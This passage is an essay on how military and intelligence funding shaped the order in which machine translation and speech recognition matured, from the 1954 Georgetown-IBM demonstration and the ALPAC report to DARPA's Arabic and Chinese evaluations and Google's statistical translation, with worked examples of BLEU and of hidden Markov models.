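# How demand from security agencies has affected which AI capabilities matured first

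## How a large buyer can change the order in which capabilities arrive

Security agencies are the military, intelligence and police bodies that fund, buy or test technology for defence, espionage or public security. They have funded artificial intelligence research since the 1950s, often for a single task, such as reading Russian scientific journals or recognising a face on camera. A capability here means a task that an AI system can do to a stated standard, such as transcribing telephone speech below a given error rate. Some capabilities matured decades before others, and security agencies were early customers for several of them. That alone does not show that their money set the order, because a large customer can also seek out a capability that was already maturing.

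AI research in the United States began with private money. The Rockefeller Foundation granted $7,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name, and companies paid the researchers they sent, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). The Air Force paid for almost all of the Logic Theorist, a 1956 theorem-proving program that many regard as the first successful AI program. Military funding expanded after the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA, opened its Information Processing Techniques Office in 1962. DARPA provided most of the national support for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s. In the Council's budget tables, its share of federal AI money was about 73% in 1984 and 68% in 1988. The National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026) shows a much smaller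 share for fiscal 2025, roughly 14%, or an estimated $323.9 million of $2,357.4 million in federal AI research. The two counts use different categories, and the later one gives no separate figure for the intelligence agencies.

### The agencies

The US government created DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957. Its budget across all fields was $4.322 billion in fiscal 2026. DARPA's programme managers choose a problem, set the targets and hire universities and companies to take the work as far as a proof of concept. Other organisations must then turn the result into equipment or products. DARPA can therefore decide which task gets attention, but it has much less say over whether anybody adopts the result.

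The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which dates from 2007, is modeled on DARPA and serves the intelligence agencies. It does not deploy technology in the field but hands its results to the agencies it serves (IARPA, *Our Mission*). It also looks for technology that companies already have. In July 2026, it opened an online platform to match firms to intelligence requirements (Edwards, 2026, *IARPA Launches Solutions Marketplace to Streamline Industry Engagement*).

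The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, so it uses speech and translation software heavily and also sponsors research. An internal NSA article, made public through The Intercept's *How Is Human Language Technology Progressing?*, describes both roles. In a joint exercise, the NSA and Johns Hopkins University looked for ways to find new surveillance targets by analyzing the language of existing ones. Other NSA staff prepared voice and translation tools for deployment across the agency in 2012.

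The CIA matters here mostly as a buyer and an investor. Its venture fund, In-Q-Tel, is a non-profit founded in 1999 that invests in young firms whose products the intelligence agencies might use. Those firms usually have other investors and customers, so the fund's influence on what they build is hard to isolate. China's public security bureaus, the local police authorities under the Ministry of Public Security, buy surveillance systems through many separate budgets, whereas DARPA has a single budget.

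The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a civilian body that tests technology for defence and intelligence agencies. *NIST-DARPA Interagency Agreement* (Pallett, 1993) describes an arrangement under which NIST coordinated the design and distribution of speech and language datasets for DARPA's researchers, designed the benchmark tests and analysed the results. NIST's *Past Projects* lists similar later work for DARPA, IARPA and the US Army, covering translation, keyword search in recorded speech and the detection of activities in surveillance video.

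### Five levers

An agency can pay for a capability in several ways. One is a research grant, which funds people and machines before anyone knows whether the task is feasible. In the 1960s Project MAC, a DARPA-funded computing project at MIT, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI research that had few specific objectives.

When a buyer funds a dataset, it can also help teams that never receive a grant. DARPA's speech research produced TIMIT, a collection of recorded and transcribed sentences. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that TIMIT became an influential benchmark for speech recognition. A shared evaluation also defines what counts as success. Between 2008 and 2013, NIST ran yearly tests for a DARPA programme to turn images of foreign text, especially handwritten Arabic, into English.

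Prizes pay only for results, and they attract people who would not apply for a defence contract. DARPA offers up to $10 million in its challenges, the best known of which are the races for driverless vehicles. Procurement pays for a working system. The CIA is trying to shorten its acquisition process to six months to get AI sooner, according to Bennet's *CIA Director John Ratcliffe Reports on Milestones in Tech Procurement Reform* (2026).

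Procurement comes late in a capability's development, so a purchase order on its own shows only that the product was good enough to buy. That makes it weak evidence that the buyer influenced the development. It is still some evidence, because a company that expects a large contract may invest years in advance.

### The common task method

The common task method is research organised around a shared dataset, a fixed score and regular public evaluations that all teams enter. *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science* (Liberman, 2016) credits DARPA with inventing it in the 1980s to overcome obstacles in machine translation and speech recognition. But *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces many of its principles to a 1959 doctoral thesis on handwritten characters by Bill Highleyman, who sent his data to other researchers. By that account, DARPA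 had the authority and money to make the method a norm.

In practice the sponsor picks a narrow problem, say, naming the digit in a small grey image. It releases examples with the right answers, which teams use to build their systems, and holds back a further set. Each system then runs on the held-back examples, and its score is the average error over them:

score = (1/n) × (sum of the errors on n held-back examples)

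A system's score on held-back examples is a fair estimate of its performance on new cases if the teams have not used those examples to build their systems, the examples are independent draws from the same source as the new cases, and there are enough of them. A system that passes on clean recordings may still fail on a bad telephone line, so a good score shows only that a capability has arrived for conditions like those of the test.

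Open evaluations are attractive to an agency because teams it does not pay will also work on its task. The DARPA and NIST speech evaluations drew in AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI alongside the contractors. The National Research Council found that every participant quickly adopted whatever technique had done best. NIST has repeatedly run open counterparts to closed DARPA programmes, including evaluations of language technology for languages with little data and of software that detects when somebody is speaking.

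The Council also reported that the same pressure may have narrowed the range of approaches researchers tried. Researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered an earlier period of "patient money", when DARPA asked language researchers for no deliverables. One of them dated the change to Anthony Tether, who became director in 2001, and summed up the new approach as "show me the metrics". A sponsor that funds only what it can score will favour tasks like transcription, which has a right answer that anyone can check, over tasks like making good judgements about a conversation, which has no such answer.

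Insiders rate the method very highly. A special issue of AI Magazine (2020) credits it, along with quantitative targets and steady multiyear funding, for the core technology behind automatic transcription and translation. Charles Wayne, who had managed DARPA programmes, and Mark Liberman, who had taken part in them since the mid-1980s, wrote the issue's article on language. They know what happened inside the programmes, but not necessarily what would have happened otherwise.

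### Steering, acceleration and following

An agency steers AI development when it causes one capability to mature before another that would otherwise have come first. It accelerates development when it makes a capability arrive sooner without changing the order. It follows when it funds or buys a capability that was already maturing for other reasons.

A buyer that provides most of a field's funding can speed up the whole field without changing which capabilities arrive first. During the first ten to fifteen years of DARPA's AI programme, its managers spread their money across problem solving, language, pattern recognition, theorem proving, graphics and other areas. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and other leading researchers could treat their work as essentially free of immediate applications. The pressure to favour particular tasks grew after 1969, when Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment,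 which limited defence funding of basic research to work of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions.

One way to judge whether an agency steered research or followed it is to find out who was paying for the task before the agency arrived. If companies already had teams on it, the agency probably sped up the work at most. If nobody did, the agency may have steered it. Checking this requires records of what researchers were doing, and an agency's announcements are a poor substitute. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, searched 7,187 documents from US Defense Department calls for research proposals, issued between 2007 and 2023, and read selected programmes closely. They found influence in both directions. The calls pulled academics towards military problems, and what laboratories could offer shaped the military's priorities. After 2021,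 AI appeared increasingly often in calls for other fields, which looks much like the department following research rather than steering it. However, the documents show only what the department hoped to fund, not what it did fund.

One way to judge how much an agency affected when a capability arrived is to compare its contractors with rivals who had no agency money. If the rivals reached the same standard within a year or two, the agency had little effect on the timing. The comparison is imperfect, because a team with no contract may still have trained on the agency's data and entered its evaluations.

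Funding cuts also offer evidence of a buyer's influence. In the 1970s DARPA moved funds out of robotics, which hurt institutions such as the Stanford Research Institute that had committed heavily to the field. When DARPA ended its first large speech programme in the same decade, IBM and other companies continued the research. The contrast suggests that robotics research depended more on a single customer. However, an agency may leave a field because progress has already stalled, so slow progress after a cut may not be a result of the cut.

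None of this evidence comes from an experiment. Steering is the hardest of the three claims to support because it involves both the capability that the agency paid for and the one that would have come first without that funding.

### An illustrative model of arrival times

A little arithmetic shows when steering is possible. The numbers are invented, and the model is an illustration with no claim to fit any real programme. Suppose that capability i arrives after

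T = D / (g + p)

years, where D is the total effort it needs, g is the effort the agency puts in each year and p is the yearly effort of everyone else. Let capability A need 60 units and capability B need 40, and let everyone else put 4 units a year into each. Without the agency, A takes 15 years and B takes 10. If the agency adds 6 units a year to A, A takes 60/10 = 6 years and comes first. The table varies the agency's part and leaves B alone.

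| Agency effort on A | A arrives (years) | B arrives (years) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 10 | – |
| 1 unit a year | 12 | 10 | Acceleration |
| 6 units a year | 6 | 10 | Steering |
| 6 units a year, stopping after year 3 | 10.5 | 10 | Acceleration |
| 6 units a year, starting in year 14 | 14.4 | 10 | Following |
| 6 units a year, with every D and p a hundred times larger | 14.8 | 10 | Almost none |

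To reverse the order, the agency has to spend more than (D of A × p of B / D of B) − p of A each year, and in the small field that threshold is 2 units. It also has to sustain the spending. If it spends 6 units a year and stops after three years, A still arrives half a year after B. In the last row, the agency spends the same amount as before but brings A forward by about 0.2 years, because the field has grown. Reversing the order would now take more than 200 units a year. US policy already assumes a large private effort, and the National Science and Technology Council describes federal AI research as work that "intentionally complements industry investments".

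The model treats p as fixed, although the agency can change it. A public dataset may draw in outside teams, and a generous contract may pull researchers away from B. Economists have tried to measure such effects for defence research in general.

It also omits spillovers, meaning benefits to work the agency did not pay for. Suppose half of the agency's 6 units on A are equally useful for B. Then B arrives in 40/7 years, about 5.7, which is still before A, so the agency has sped up both without changing their order. Spillovers on that scale are plausible. Early AI researchers found that work on one problem carried over easily to others, and LISP, a programming language that McCarthy developed for AI, influenced the design of languages with very different purposes, such as Java.

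Some capabilities depend on ideas that funding cannot produce. The formula assumes a known D that spending steadily reduces, but nobody in the field has been good at estimating D. In 1966 Minsky and Seymour Papert, with strong DARPA backing, set a group of students to build "a significant portion of a visual system" in one summer. The students did not come close. If a task requires a method that no one has thought of, doubling g may produce twice as many failed attempts. The missing method may also come from outside the funded field, as it did in speech recognition, where the most effective products came to rely on techniques from mathematics and statistics.

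The model fits general-purpose systems least well. It gives each capability its own D, which made sense when translation programs and speech recognisers were built separately. But a large language model learns to translate, summarise and write code in the same training. An agency that pays only for translation therefore adds its 6 units to the demand for one use of a system whose development also depends on demand for all its other uses.

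## Machine translation: Russian in the 1950s, Arabic and Chinese after 2001

Machine translation is the use of computers to translate text from one human language into another. US security agencies have funded it on a large scale twice: from 1956 to the mid-1960s, mainly to read Russian, and from 2001, to read Arabic and Chinese. The first effort never produced scientific translations that readers could rely on without an editor, while the second helped to produce a free public service within about five years. Because the agencies asked for particular languages, translation is a fairly direct test of whether their funding changed the order in which capabilities matured. If it did, good software for Russian, Arabic or Chinese should have appeared before good software for languages that businesses and civilian governments needed more.

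### The 1954 demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences in Latin letters, and an IBM 701 computer printed English versions almost at once. One read "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The *New York Times* reported the event on its front page the next day. Linguists at Georgetown University had written the dictionary and the rules. IBM had programmed the machine, which was normally used for nuclear physics, rocket trajectories and weather forecasting.

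The system was tiny. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, reconstructs it from the programmers' and linguists' own accounts. The dictionary held 250 items, mostly word stems and endings, each with no more than two English equivalents. Six rules chose between the equivalents and settled the word order. Every item carried three codes. The first selected a rule, and the other two were marks that the rules for neighbouring items could use.

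The word *ugla*, "of the angle", shows the procedure. The program split it into the stem *ugl-*, which could mean "coal" or "angle", and the ending *-a*. The stem's first code, 121, started a rule that checked the second code of the next item, where 221 would select "coal" and 222 "angle". The ending carried 222, so the program chose "angle". The ending's first code, 131, then started another rule, which searched the preceding item for the mark 23. The program found none, so it took the ending's first equivalent, "of", and moved it in front of the noun.

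This worked because the linguists had picked the sentences. The rules could take only adjacent items into account and did not use categories such as noun and verb. The sentences included no questions or negatives. Most of the sixty or so concerned organic chemistry and followed a few fixed patterns ("They produce alcohol out of potatoes"). The team had written dictionary entries and codes specially for the twenty or so on other subjects, which the journalists liked best. Hutchins concludes that a bigger dictionary could have handled more chemistry sentences of the same patterns, but that the approach could never have been extended to the language in general. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, told reporters that computer translation in important fields might be "an accomplished fact" in five years, perhaps three.

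### Who paid, and why Russian

No security agency had paid for any of this. Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation had suggested in 1949 that a computer might treat a Russian article as English in code, and he sponsored the field's first conference, at MIT in 1952. Dostert arrived sceptical but left enthusiastic. He then persuaded Thomas J. Watson of IBM, whom he knew personally, to collaborate.

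There were practical scientific reasons to choose Russian. *Cracking the code of scientific Russian* (Physics Today, 2017), a summary of the historian Michael Gordin's book *Scientific Babel*, cites a 1948 study which found that a third of scientific papers not written in English were in Russian. In 1947, only 17 American high schools taught the language. Many scientists believed that technical Russian, with its limited vocabulary and few verb tenses, would be much easier to translate than a novel.

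Dostert also had political motives. During the war he had worked for the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's predecessor, and he was a good friend of Allen Dulles, the CIA's director. According to Hutchins, Dostert chose Russian because the government was worried about how little it knew of Soviet activities, and one of his main aims was to attract research money. The agencies therefore influenced the choice of language before they had spent anything, because a researcher hoping for their support could guess what they wanted.

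The money took two years to arrive. Early in 1956 the Soviet Academy of Sciences announced that its BESM computer had translated English into Russian, and in June Georgetown received a grant, officially from the National Science Foundation. Hutchins writes that the funds came from the CIA. According to the project's own accounts, in *General Report, 1952-1963* (Macdonald 1963), the Foundation contributed $35,000 and the CIA $65,000, but the whole sum was recorded as a Foundation grant. Over the life of the project, the CIA supplied about $1.62 million of the $1.73 million in funding, or 94%.

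The CIA, the project's principal sponsor, cared less about language processing by computer than about steadily improving translation from Russian to English in certain sciences, according to Dostert's preface to Macdonald's report. In September 1957 the project added research on German, French, Arabic and Chinese, but mainly to see whether problems in those languages could help researchers understand Russian.

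More than twenty researchers joined the project in its first year. Within months they had dropped the 1954 coding scheme, and by January 1957 they had split into four groups with rival methods. Dostert encouraged the groups to compete. A full comparison was due in early 1958, but only one group was ready for any test. It translated a single Russian sentence about chemistry, using special procedures added for the occasion. Macdonald reports that the result would have been unacceptable without those procedures.

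### The ALPAC report

By 1963 the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had formed a joint group to coordinate their spending on language research. The group wanted independent advice, so the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories and with funding from the three agencies. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) said an agency could justify supporting such research if it was intellectually interesting and relevant to the agency's mission, or if it clearly promised to make work cheaper or better. The committee thought most of the money had been spent for the second, practical reason, and it judged the results by that standard.

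ALPAC began by asking whether the government was short of translation, and found a surplus of translators. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 people registered for translation work and no requests for a full-time translator. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government translation office, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. ALPAC encountered no intelligence organisation that was asking for more money for human translation. Some witnesses said the agencies lacked the analysts to read more than they already received.

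The Air Force was the main user of machine output. Its Foreign Technology Division ran Russian text through a computer and then had editors correct the English. ALPAC compared that service with the alternatives:

| Route | Cost per 1,000 words | Time to deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force in-house translators | $40 | – |
| Air Force machine output with editing | $36 | 109 days on average, 44 if urgent |
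| Outside contractors | $33 | Usually 65 days, plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $16 | 50 pages in 15 days |

The last price is per 1,000 English words and the others are per 1,000 Russian words. On these figures, a contractor would have needed about 72 days for a 5,000-word article. The machine route would have been faster only for documents longer than about 34,000 words, because (109 − 65) / 1.3 ≈ 34. Most of the machine route's delay came from editing, production and queues between the steps, so a faster computer would not have helped much.

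Machine translations were hard to use without human editing. In a test on physics texts, people who read the raw machine output were 21% slower than readers of a human translation and had 29% lower comprehension. ALPAC wrote, "There is no emergency in the field of translation," and saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation. It still recommended support for the study of language by computer as a science, for which Pierce later suggested $2.5 million to $3 million a year.

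The committee put government spending on machine translation over ten years at about $20 million, more than the government spent on all its translation in one year. The National Academies' *Government Support of Machine-Translation Research*, an appendix to the report, attributes $11.9 million of this to the Defense Department, $6.6 million to the National Science Foundation and $1.3 million to the CIA, not counting CIA money that passed through the Foundation. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks American research on machine translation received closer to $12 million to $13 million. The $20 million includes conferences, a British research unit, linguistic work at the University of Pennsylvania that had little to do with translation, and Air Force grants, perhaps two thirds of which went to computer equipment.

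Hutchins accepts that the translations were poor and that ALPAC was right to be sceptical. His main objection is that the committee considered only the needs of American scientists and government agencies, almost entirely for Russian, and ignored those of commerce and industry in an expanding world economy. He also objects that it compared output from general-purpose systems, two of them still experimental, with the polished sentences of 1954, as if the field had regressed. The first objection matters more here, because a surplus of Russian translators in Washington was a good reason for the Air Force to stop buying machine translation but had no bearing on whether a manufacturer might one day want its manuals in German.

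### What happened when the money stopped

Hutchins credits the report with ending substantial American funding for some twenty years, though the decline had started earlier. The universities of Washington and Michigan had ended their projects in 1962 and Harvard in 1964, and the CIA had stopped supporting Georgetown in March 1963, more than three years before the report came out. Some work continued afterwards, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Nelson (1967), in *Science*, counted the CIA among the few American institutions that still had a project.

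The cut shows that American research depended on a few government buyers, but more money might not have produced good translation. Victor Yngve, who ran MIT's project, told ALPAC that the field lacked basic knowledge and that nobody could guess how soon it would come. He had written in 1964 that translation had reached a "semantic barrier" and that a machine would have to understand a text to translate it adequately. If he was right about the missing knowledge, spending another $10 million on the same rules and dictionaries would have improved translation little.

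Civilian buyers, who wanted languages other than Russian, revived parts of the field. The German company Siemens paid for the Texas project to restart in 1978. In Canada, which has to publish in English and French, a system called METEO began translating weather bulletins in 1977. Peter Toma, a programmer who had left Georgetown in 1962, later built Systran, a rule-based system with roots in the Georgetown software. The US Air Force adopted it for Russian in 1970, and the European Commission bought an English–French version a few years later. The CIA's spending on Russian thus also helped European institutions, although Toma and his later customers had to do much more work first.

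### Translation as statistics

In 1988 an IBM team with a background in speech recognition presented the idea that machine translation had been missing, a way to translate without hand-written grammar. The team started with French, and Mitchell's *Whether Something Works* describes how it learned from the Canadian Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates that Canada publishes in English and French. Those millions of words had been translated because Canada has two official languages, not for computer science research.

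IBM's method treats a French sentence *f* as an English sentence *e* that has passed through a noisy channel and come out garbled. The task is to recover the most probable original. By Bayes' rule, this is the English sentence with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e)

The first factor, the language model, is the probability that someone would write the English sentence *e*. The second, the translation model, is the probability that *e* would be translated as *f*. A program estimates the two separately, then searches for the English sentence with the highest product.

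To build the translation model, the program needs pairs of sentences that are translations of each other, but the pairs don't show which words match. Suppose there are only two pairs, "the house" with "la maison" and "the flower" with "la fleur". At the start, every French word is an equally likely translation of every English word, so the program divides each French word evenly between the two English words in its pair. "The" gets half a count of "la" from each pair, which makes one, and half a count each of "maison" and "fleur". Its total is two, so the new probability that "the" becomes "la" is 1/2, against 1/4 for each of the others.

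The program then goes through the pairs again with the new probabilities. "House" now produces "maison" with probability 1/2 and "the" does so with probability 1/4, so "house" gets two thirds of the credit for "maison". After the second pass, the probability of "la" given "the" rises to 0.6, and that of "maison" given "house" to 0.57. Further passes push both towards 1. Given enough real text, the IBM team's program learned to connect "starred" with "marquées d'un astérisque" in a similar way.

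The language model handles much of what is left, including word order. To use invented numbers, a simple translation model might give "the blue house" and "the house blue" the same probability, 0.02, as translations of "la maison bleue". If the language model gives the first phrase 0.0003 and the second 0.000001, the products are 0.000006 and 0.00000002, so the program prints "the blue house". The language model needs no translations, so a team can improve it with any ordinary English text it can find.

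Linguists attacked the approach, and at a conference in 1992 Yorick Wilks predicted that IBM would have to add linguistic knowledge to improve much further. The team was already doing some of this. Its paper for the same conference described grammatical adjustments, such as undoing the inversion in questions, that made French and English sentences more alike before statistical translation. The team kept whatever improved the results. DARPA ran its own translation evaluations in the early 1990s, but IBM had already presented the statistical method, so DARPA was following IBM in this.

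### Scoring a translation

A competition on a fixed score, the common task method, needs a score that is cheap to compute. Human judges are slow, and a research team may want to test a change every day. IBM researchers supplied an answer in 2001 with BLEU, which compares a system's output with one or more human translations. It measures what share of the output's single words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in the human version. The formula is

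BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where p₁ to p₄ are the four shares. B is a penalty for output that is too short: if the output has c words and the reference r, and c is smaller than r, then B = e^(1 − r/c). Otherwise B is 1.

Suppose the human translation is "the minister arrived in the capital on Monday" and the system prints "the minister arrived in capital on Monday".

| Length of run | Runs in the output | Runs also in the reference | Share |
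|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 7 | 7 | 1.00 |
| 2 words | 6 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 3 words | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 4 words | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

The four shares multiply to 0.125, and the fourth root of that is 0.595. The output has 7 words and the reference has 8, so B = e^(1 − 8/7) = 0.867. The score is 0.595 × 0.867, or about 0.52. Omitting one "the" has lowered the score by nearly half, although it would not mislead any reader. BLEU can also give a high score to a fluent sentence that gets one crucial name wrong. It is more useful over a whole test set, where such scoring errors partly average out, and mainly for ranking similar systems.

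### Arabic and Chinese

In 2001 DARPA began yearly translation tests within a programme called TIDES, according to NIST (2010). The programme focused on translating Arabic and Chinese into English. Statistical systems needed large amounts of translated text in those languages, and nobody had assembled a suitable collection. Ma and Cieri's *Corpus Support for Machine Translation at LDC* describes how the Linguistic Data Consortium, an archive at the University of Pennsylvania, began building one with very little data.

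The consortium first asked for text from institutions that already published in several languages, such as the United Nations and the government of Hong Kong. It wrote a program that searched thousands of websites a day for pages that were translations of each other, and another that matched their sentences even when a translator had left some out. When it still lacked text, it hired translation companies. Staff checked about 1,200 words of every delivery, deducted points for each error and sent the batch back if the deductions passed 40 points. By the end of TIDES the consortium had 210 million words of Chinese with English translations and 110 million words of Arabic. Most of this was publicly available, including to teams without a DARPA contract.

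Twenty teams from seven countries took part in the 2005 evaluation. Entry was free, but each team had to explain its methods at a workshop with the government sponsors. The test consisted of 100 news articles in each language, with four independent human translations of each. In the official results from NIST (2005), the main track, where the shared collection was the only permitted source of translated text, included these scores:

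| System | Arabic to English | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.5131 | 0.3531 |
| Information Sciences Institute (ISI), University of Southern California | 0.4657 | 0.3073 |
| IBM | 0.4646 | 0.2571 |
| University of Maryland | 0.4497 | 0.3000 |
| Systran | 0.1079 | 0.1471 |

Systran, the rule-based system with roots at Georgetown, came far behind. The gap probably exaggerates the difference in quality, since BLEU favours systems trained on similar text, which pick up the habits of news translators. The result for the British company Linear B is another reason for caution. It had people who knew no Arabic choose among English phrases that its software proposed, which should have made the English read better, but it scored 0.4300, less than five fully automatic systems. Even so, Systran's score on Arabic was less than a quarter of ISI's, and the choice of measure is unlikely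 to explain all of that difference.

GALE, the DARPA programme that followed TIDES, kept Arabic and Chinese as source languages and added speech. NIST's *Machine Translation Evaluation for GALE* (2010) explains that the evaluation counted the edits a person would have to make for the output to be fluent and have the full meaning of the reference translation. The example about the minister needs one edit.

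### Google's part

Google was new to the evaluation, but Franz Och, one of its research scientists, had already worked in the field at ISI, which came second, before moving to Google in 2004. Och (2005) says in *The machines do the translating* that the system learned its model from translated documents and that Google's computers made it easy to run many experiments on huge data sets.

The evaluation roughly separates the effect of Google's own resources from that of the shared ones. In a second track, teams could use any public text from before December 2004. Google scored 0.5137 on Arabic in that track, compared with 0.5131 on the shared data, and its Chinese score was slightly lower than on the shared data. Extra translated text from the web therefore seems to have added almost nothing that year. English text may have added more. The evaluation plan from NIST (2005) restricted only bilingual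 material in the main track, so a company with a vast store of public English could use it for the language model and still enter.

The effect was larger in the next year's results. On the main Arabic test set in NIST (2006), Google scored 0.4281 with the shared collection, 0.4535 with any public text and 0.4569 with private data added. IBM, the runner-up on the shared data, scored 0.3954. On Chinese, ISI beat Google on the shared data by 0.3393 to 0.3316. Google's text and computing thus added a few hundredths of a point. Several universities and companies had scored nearly as well as Google with the data that DARPA had paid for, and most of the teams would have had little to train on without it. In 2005, the best Arabic score from a team other than Google was 0.4657.

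In April 2006, about five years after the first TIDES evaluation, Google put its statistical system online for Arabic and English. Chinese followed soon after. Google's public service kept using Systran's software for most other languages, including French, German and Spanish, until 2007.

### Did the agencies change the order of languages?

The case that security agencies steered machine translation is strongest for Arabic. IBM had started with French, and an industry that followed trade would probably have moved on to German, Spanish or Japanese. But Arabic was the first language Google switched to a statistical system, and it was one of the two languages for which DARPA had funded data and yearly tests. Google may have started with Arabic partly because it had the most to gain there, since Systran's rule-based Arabic translation was very poor while rule-based French and Spanish were already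 tolerable. But that doesn't explain why researchers had 110 million words of translated Arabic to work with.

For Chinese, demand from security agencies more likely sped up work that companies would have done anyway. China's foreign trade was growing quickly, and large companies had their own reasons to want translation. Research institutes in China, Japan and Germany entered the Chinese evaluation, and some had no obvious dependence on American defence money. The shared data and tests probably brought good Chinese translation forward by some years.

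In the 1950s, security agencies steered American machine translation research towards Russian. The CIA paid for nearly all of the largest American project and wanted only translation from Russian into English. This funding did not produce the capability, because the rules and dictionaries of the time were not good enough. When statistical methods eventually worked, they did so first for French and then for Arabic and Chinese, so the heavy spending of the 1950s had not given Russian a lead.

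Canada and the European institutions also influenced which languages machine translation handled well first, because the law required them to publish in several languages and their archives later became training data. A system that learns from translations will do best where people have already translated a great deal, whoever pays for the research. The supply of existing translations also limited what security agencies could do. Ma and Cieri report that the consortium's search program found more than a million words of Thai and English in a week but not much Urdu, probably because little existed. For such a language, an agency had to pay translators, at a far higher price per word.

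Later programmes took on languages with even less text. DARPA's LORELEI, which began in 2015, aimed to provide a rough understanding of an unfamiliar language within days of an emergency, and its tests included Uyghur, Tigrinya and Oromo. IARPA's MATERIAL, from 2017, worked on finding and summarising documents in languages such as Swahili, Tagalog and Somali. Few companies would have put these languages first, though Google already offered translation for Swahili, Filipino (the standard form of Tagalog) and Somali when MATERIAL began. MATERIAL may still have improved translation quality or search in those three languages, and search was closer to what IARPA wanted.

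By then commercial use largely determined which languages came first. In November 2016 Google started to replace its statistical systems with neural networks, which learn the whole translation in a single model. It began with translation between English and eight languages that together made up over a third of requests to its service: French, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Turkish. Arabic and Russian followed in 2017. Any lead that DARPA had given Arabic in 2006 lasted about a decade at most.

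In 2025 and 2026 translation is hardly a separate capability for the major languages, because general-purpose language models do it along with everything else. By 2025 the best of these models matched or beat dedicated systems in the field's annual public comparison. Google's service had reached 243 languages in 2024. Russian, Arabic and Chinese are well served, but so are French, Spanish and Japanese, and the remaining differences mostly follow how much text each language has online. The same pattern appears within Arabic, where translation works better for the formal language of newspapers than for the spoken dialects that people use in messages. In the 2006 evaluation Google scored 0.4814 on Arabic news reports and 0.3225 on posts from internet newsgroups. DARPA's focus on news may have contributed to that gap, although formal Arabic would have had more translated text anyway.

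## Speech recognition: from a 1971 military target to dictation software and Siri

Speech recognition converts spoken words into text or commands. Its two kinds of user have very different needs. A person dictating a letter speaks clearly into a good microphone and can repeat anything the machine gets wrong. An intelligence analyst wants to know what two strangers are saying on a bad telephone line, perhaps in a language that few colleagues understand. DARPA has paid for research on both tasks. General dictation software that accepted continuous English speech went on sale in 1997, about twenty years before machines could transcribe English telephone calls roughly as well as people. Software for other people's conversations should have matured earlier if security agencies had steered the technology towards their most distinctive need.

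### The 1971 targets

Bell Laboratories built an early speech recogniser, Audrey, in 1952. It got 97% to 99% of spoken digits right, according to Soniox's *A brief history of speech recognition* (2026), but only after engineers had adjusted it to a single speaker, who had to pause between words. In 1969 John Pierce, who had chaired ALPAC, attacked the field in a letter to an acoustics journal. He doubted that anyone needed to talk to a computer, and compared the idea to insisting that a car "should respond to gee", a command for horses (quoted in Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*, 2022).

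Two years later Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, started the Speech Understanding Research programme against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, which Pierce also chaired. Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His own advisers, who included the AI researcher Allen Newell, recommended an easier target of 1,000 words, a limited number of speakers, a quiet room and a restricted subject. The National Research Council reports that Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to continue the programme for five more.

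Raj Reddy led the work at Carnegie Mellon University, one of the main contractors. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, he lists the other targets. The system had to accept connected speech, which has no pauses between words. It had to keep semantic errors below 10%. These are mistakes about what the speaker meant, so a misheard "the" might not count. It could use about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech. Reddy adds that researchers had almost no experience with connected speech when the programme began, so DARPA was not simply buying a technology that companies were about to finish.

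### How Dragon and Harpy worked

Carnegie Mellon built several systems in succession. Hearsay-I, demonstrated in 1972, had separate modules for sound, grammar and meaning that proposed words and checked each other's proposals. It got 69% of sentences wrong over a range of tasks. In 1974 a graduate student, James Baker, demonstrated Dragon, which combined sound, grammar and meaning in one probabilistic model. Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong but ran five to ten times slower than Hearsay-I.

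Dragon used a hidden Markov model. Such a model describes a process that moves through a series of states, where the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The program cannot observe the states, which here correspond to parts of words. It observes only the sound, and each state produces some sounds more often than others. The task is to find the word sequence *W* that is most probable given the sound *A*. By Bayes' rule, which IBM later applied to translation in the same way, this is the sequence with the highest value of

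P(W) × P(A | W)

Suppose that someone says "any new papers" and that the program has two candidates for each word. All the numbers here are invented. "Any" and "many" are equally likely to start a sentence, so each begins with 0.5. The probabilities of one word following another are:

| From | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| any | new / few | 0.8 / 0.2 |
| many | new / few | 0.6 / 0.4 |
| new | papers / vapours | 0.9 / 0.1 |
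| few | papers / vapours | 0.7 / 0.3 |

The program works from left to right. For each candidate word, it keeps only the best path ending in that word and multiplies the path's score by how well the word fits the sound.

| Candidate | Fit with the sound | Best path ending there | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| any | 0.6 | any | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.300 |
| many | 0.5 | many | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.250 |
| new | 0.3 | any new | 0.300 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.072 |
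| few | 0.4 | many few | 0.250 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.040 |
| papers | 0.5 | any new papers | 0.072 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.0324 |
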